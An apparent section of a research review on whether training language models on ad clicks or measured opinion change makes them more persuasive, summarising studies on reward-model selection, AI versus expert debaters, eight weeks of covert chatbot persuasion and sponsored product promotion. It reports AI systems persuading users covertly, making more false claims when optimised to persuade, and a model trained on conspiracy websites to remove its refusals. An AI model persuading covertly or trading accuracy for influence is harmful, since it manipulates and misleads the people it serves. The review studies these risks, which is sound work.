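The number of sales each text caused would be a better reward, but hardly anyone could reach enough people to measure it. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting the difference between 500 and 470 purchases per 100,000 people takes about 840,000 people in each group. If a second text caused 33 extra sales per 100,000 instead of 30, distinguishing the two would take about 87 million people per text. The comparison between click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% needed about 121,600 impressions per text. A company that needs millions of preference pairs therefore has little choice but to use clicks or predictions.

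### Training on measured changes of opinion

Researchers can also ask people what they think before and after a message and train on the difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

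The researchers trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 of the conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Nextdoor used the same best-of-N method for subject lines, but selected for clicks instead of opinion change.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They tested both methods on two of Meta's open Llama models.

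| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 percentage points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 percentage points |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Commercial models gained less, 0.63 points on average, possibly because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from.

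Much of the persuasive effect seems to have come from factual claims. Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to give lots of facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. But models were less accurate when they made more claims. For a newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to give facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

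The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. In Microsoft's search ads, by contrast, an invented "free shipping" raised predicted clicks directly. Accuracy fell in both cases, but perhaps for different reasons, so a penalty for false claims may weaken a political persuader less than it weakened Microsoft's ad writer.

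### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, general-purpose models needed only a good prompt to out-argue experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, who earned bonuses for persuading well. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were given the topics three weeks in advance.

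| Persuaders | Opinion change compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

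An ad has room for only a few dozen words and cannot reply to its reader, so a model that writes headlines cannot use most of what made the models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* persuasive. In that study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message GPT-4o had written.

The effects had mostly faded among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Few click-trained systems have had their effects tracked for even a month, so nobody knows whether those effects last longer.

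The AI also raised more money. After a chat about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a fundraising firm increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Donations and purchases are actions, and what changes people's opinions may not get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

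The researchers then checked whether the versions that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation was only 0.05. The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, but it won the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, so the result doesn't show that the two effects are unrelated.

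The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signatures mainly among people who did.

Clicks and purchases are actions too, so a model trained on them may mostly learn to mobilize people who are already inclined to act. It would learn which words get a hiker with worn-out boots to buy today, but much less about how to convince someone who sees no need for boots. A sale that the ad caused is still persuasion, because the ad changed what the person did. But success at causing sales is weak evidence that a model can change beliefs.

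### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The largest effects come from experiments that pay people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

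Over eight weeks, the covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the issue had been on a ballot, the covert arguments would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%, though the 1% estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

The main obstacle was getting the message to people. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw the topic come up. Its mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open version. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

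A chatbot has more chances to persuade people when they are shopping. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, everyone had come to choose a book, so the chatbot could promote sponsored books in every conversation, and 61% of people chose a sponsored book. The small political effect is therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot could influence someone who asks it what to buy.

Velez and colleagues also scored replies with an open reward model that predicts what users like. It rated the covert replies well above overtly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training an assistant on users' approval might therefore discourage overt persuasion but not covert persuasion.

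### Whether the skill carries over

A model that has learned to win clicks for boots might also become better at arguing about politics. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this. The team, from the software company Adobe, formed 1.57 million pairs of tweets by companies. The two tweets in each pair came from the same account within 45 days and had similar content, but one had more likes.

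After training on this data, a model with 13 billion parameters picked the more popular of two new tweets about 81% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. The training also improved its predictions of other measures of engagement, such as how long people would spend reading a company's blog posts.

To see whether the skill extended to opinions, the researchers used records from an Anthropic study in which people gave their views on an issue before and after reading an argument written by AI. The model had to predict the second opinion from the first opinion and the argument. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with people's answers, compared with 0.07 for the model before training and 0.51 for GPT-4o.

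Singh and colleagues conclude that persuasive ability transfers from one domain to another, but this test only weakly supports that conclusion. Most people's views change little after reading one argument, so the model could score well by predicting that each person would keep their first opinion. Predicting how people respond to an argument is also a different skill from writing one that changes their minds. The researchers didn't show people political arguments written by the trained model.

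In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did show people the output of trained models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages, and 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to abolish the penny.

| Text | Average opinion change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
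| Llama after training on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained to imitate persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then trained on preference pairs | 0.185 |

The conspiracy stage was meant to stop the model from refusing requests to persuade. Each preference pair contained two arguments for the same claim, and the preferred argument was the one that had changed people's opinions more. The training method was closely related to direct preference optimization (DPO).

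Imitation helped and preference training added almost nothing, whereas in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* a reward model helped and imitation did not. The different starting points may explain some of this, because a model that has just trained on conspiracy websites has more to gain from imitating good arguments than an ordinary chatbot does. The preference pairs also came from the same small dataset as the arguments for imitation, so they held little new information. Preference training may still have helped, since the 95% confidence interval for that last stage runs from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.06.

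Only the last of the three stages used records of changed opinions, and none used clicks. The experiment shows that a model can become more persuasive by training on arguments, but not whether training on clicks would have the same effect.

### How good the copy is before click training

Any skill that click training adds comes on top of what a general-purpose model can already do. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads by language models with ads by human experts, without using any click data. In the first of two studies, with 400 participants, the ads targeted particular personality traits. Participants preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, which is no better than a tie.

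In the second study, with 800 participants, the ads used general principles of persuasion, such as expert authority or the popularity of a product. This time people preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. The preference was strongest for appeals to authority, at 63.0%. When participants correctly recognized an ad as AI-generated, they were less likely to choose it, but 29.4% still did.

These percentages show which ad people said they preferred when they saw two side by side, and the ads in the second study included pictures. Results based on clicks can differ. On Alibaba's shopping platform, a capable model's titles got fewer clicks than the merchants' own until researchers trained the model on clicks.

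People may prefer an elegant ad and still click on the one that puts the waterproof rating first. In that case, training on clicks mostly gives a model knowledge of a particular audience and page that a general-purpose model lacks, and does less to improve its writing. The online wine shop's trial also suggests this, because Claude outsold the shop's writers without any training on its results when writing a newsletter, which has more room for an argument than a product title.

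### Weak training or an early form of something stronger

The modest interpretation best fits the ad-writing systems described so far. AdLlama raised CTR by about 7% and CTOP by about 1% on full traffic, and better matching or clearer wording could account for much of that. These systems also write short texts, while the most persuasive AI systems rely on long conversations full of claims. Models can persuade without click training. The models that beat debaters and canvassers, and the chatbots that sold ebooks, had instructions to persuade but no known training on ad clicks.

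One reason to take click training more seriously is that a similar procedure made a small open model about 50% more persuasive when researchers rewarded changes of opinion instead of clicks. They used 56,283 conversations, whereas Meta had about 7 million preference pairs and collects more every day. Companies are also moving from single ads to sales chats, where a model can argue, answer objections and try again. A reward based on actions may even be better for anyone who wants votes, donations or sales rather than agreement, because changing opinions and getting signatures required different approaches in the petition experiments.

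Training a reward model on more clicks makes it better at predicting clicks but doesn't correct its mistakes about persuasion. The risk grows if companies start to measure the sales a conversation caused, or what customers believe after it, and train on that. Javo's makers have already run a randomized test comparing the chatbot with no chatbot, though they used it to evaluate Javo, not to train it.

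Researchers could test transfer directly and fairly cheaply. They could have an ad-writing model write arguments on subjects unrelated to shopping, both before and after click training, then measure the opinions of people randomly assigned to read one version's arguments. About 3,200 readers per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, roughly twice the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion. No company or academic group appears to have published such a test.
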